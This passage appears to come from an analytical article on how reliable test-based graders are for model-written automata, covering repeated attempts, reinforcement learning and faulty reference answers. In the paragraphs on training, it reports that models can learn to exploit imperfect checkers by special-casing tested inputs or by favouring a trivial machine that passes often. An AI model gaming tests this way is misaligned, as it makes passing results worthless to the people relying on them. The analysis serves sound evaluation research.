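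The three models in the benchmark predate the release of the grader's code, so it is very unlikely that anyone trained them against it. In the experiment with hints, however, the models saw strings on which they had failed. Shelat and colleagues say they chose counterexamples that covered all the major paths through the automaton, so that a local fix would not be enough. Even so, a revised answer that gets those strings right is weaker evidence of correctness than a first answer that does.

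Repeated attempts can undermine the premise even if the model never sees a test. Suppose a model always solves 21% of the problems and never solves the rest, and each wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing. With one attempt per problem, 25% of the problems get a pass, and 84% of those passes are right. If the model can instead try up to 20 times and keep the first answer that passes, the chance of a false pass on a problem it never solves rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The pass rate rises to 72%, but the model still solves only 21% of the problems, so only 29% of the passes are right.

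Reinforcement learning builds this kind of selection into the model. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is only pass or fail, a wrong answer that passes gets the same score as a right one. Studies of such training in 2025 and 2026 found that models can learn to exploit imperfect checkers, for instance by writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases.

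Suppose a model gives 210 right answers, 40 wrong answers that pass the tests, and 750 that fail, and training then eliminates the failures while keeping the other answers in the same proportion. Now 84% of the answers are right and every answer passes. The miss rate has risen from 5% to 100%, so a pass provides no information. Putting the new p of 84% and the old b of 5% into the formula would give a 99% chance that a passing answer is right, when the true figure is still 84%.

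The proportion of false passes can also rise if they are easier to produce. A correct machine for a forbidden word of 13 letters needs 14 states, while the machine that accepts everything needs one and passes 84% of the time. If the model's attempts at the 14-state machine pass less often than 84% of the time, training will favour the one-state machine. This can happen even if the model has no information about the grader.

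Drawing new test strings keeps a model from memorizing them, but new draws from the same distribution would not remove the one-state machine's advantage, because the 84% already assumes fresh strings. The distribution would also have to change, for example by including strings that take every transition of the reference. An exact equivalence check would give the one-state machine no reward. When no such check exists, evaluators should measure b on answers from the trained model, because an estimate made before training may be far too low.

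### Is the reference right?

A faulty reference does not matter if "likely correct" means only "probably equivalent to the reference", but it does matter if someone wants an answer to the original question, especially if that question is unclear. Unclear requests are also common in ordinary programming. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced 43.6% to 46.7% of the reviewable bugs in model-written code to underspecified prompts.

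A model and the person who wrote the reference can misread an ambiguous question in the same way, and then a wrong answer passes no matter how many strings the grader tests. When models read the question correctly, a wrong reference usually makes right answers fail, so few passing answers would have been checked against one.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this kind of doubt by setting aside a fixed probability for faults that both safety systems share, such as a mistake in the requirements. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a conservative value for well-designed systems, in line with a recommended limit in the UK's civil nuclear industry. Further evidence about either system does not reduce this probability.

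A grader can do the same with a much larger allowance. Suppose 5% of the passing answers to a set of problems agree with a faulty reference, and 97% of the other passing answers are equivalent to a correct reference. The probability that a passing answer is right is then 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. More test strings or an exact equivalence check could raise the 97% to 100%, but the probability would still be no higher than 95% until someone corrected the faulty references.
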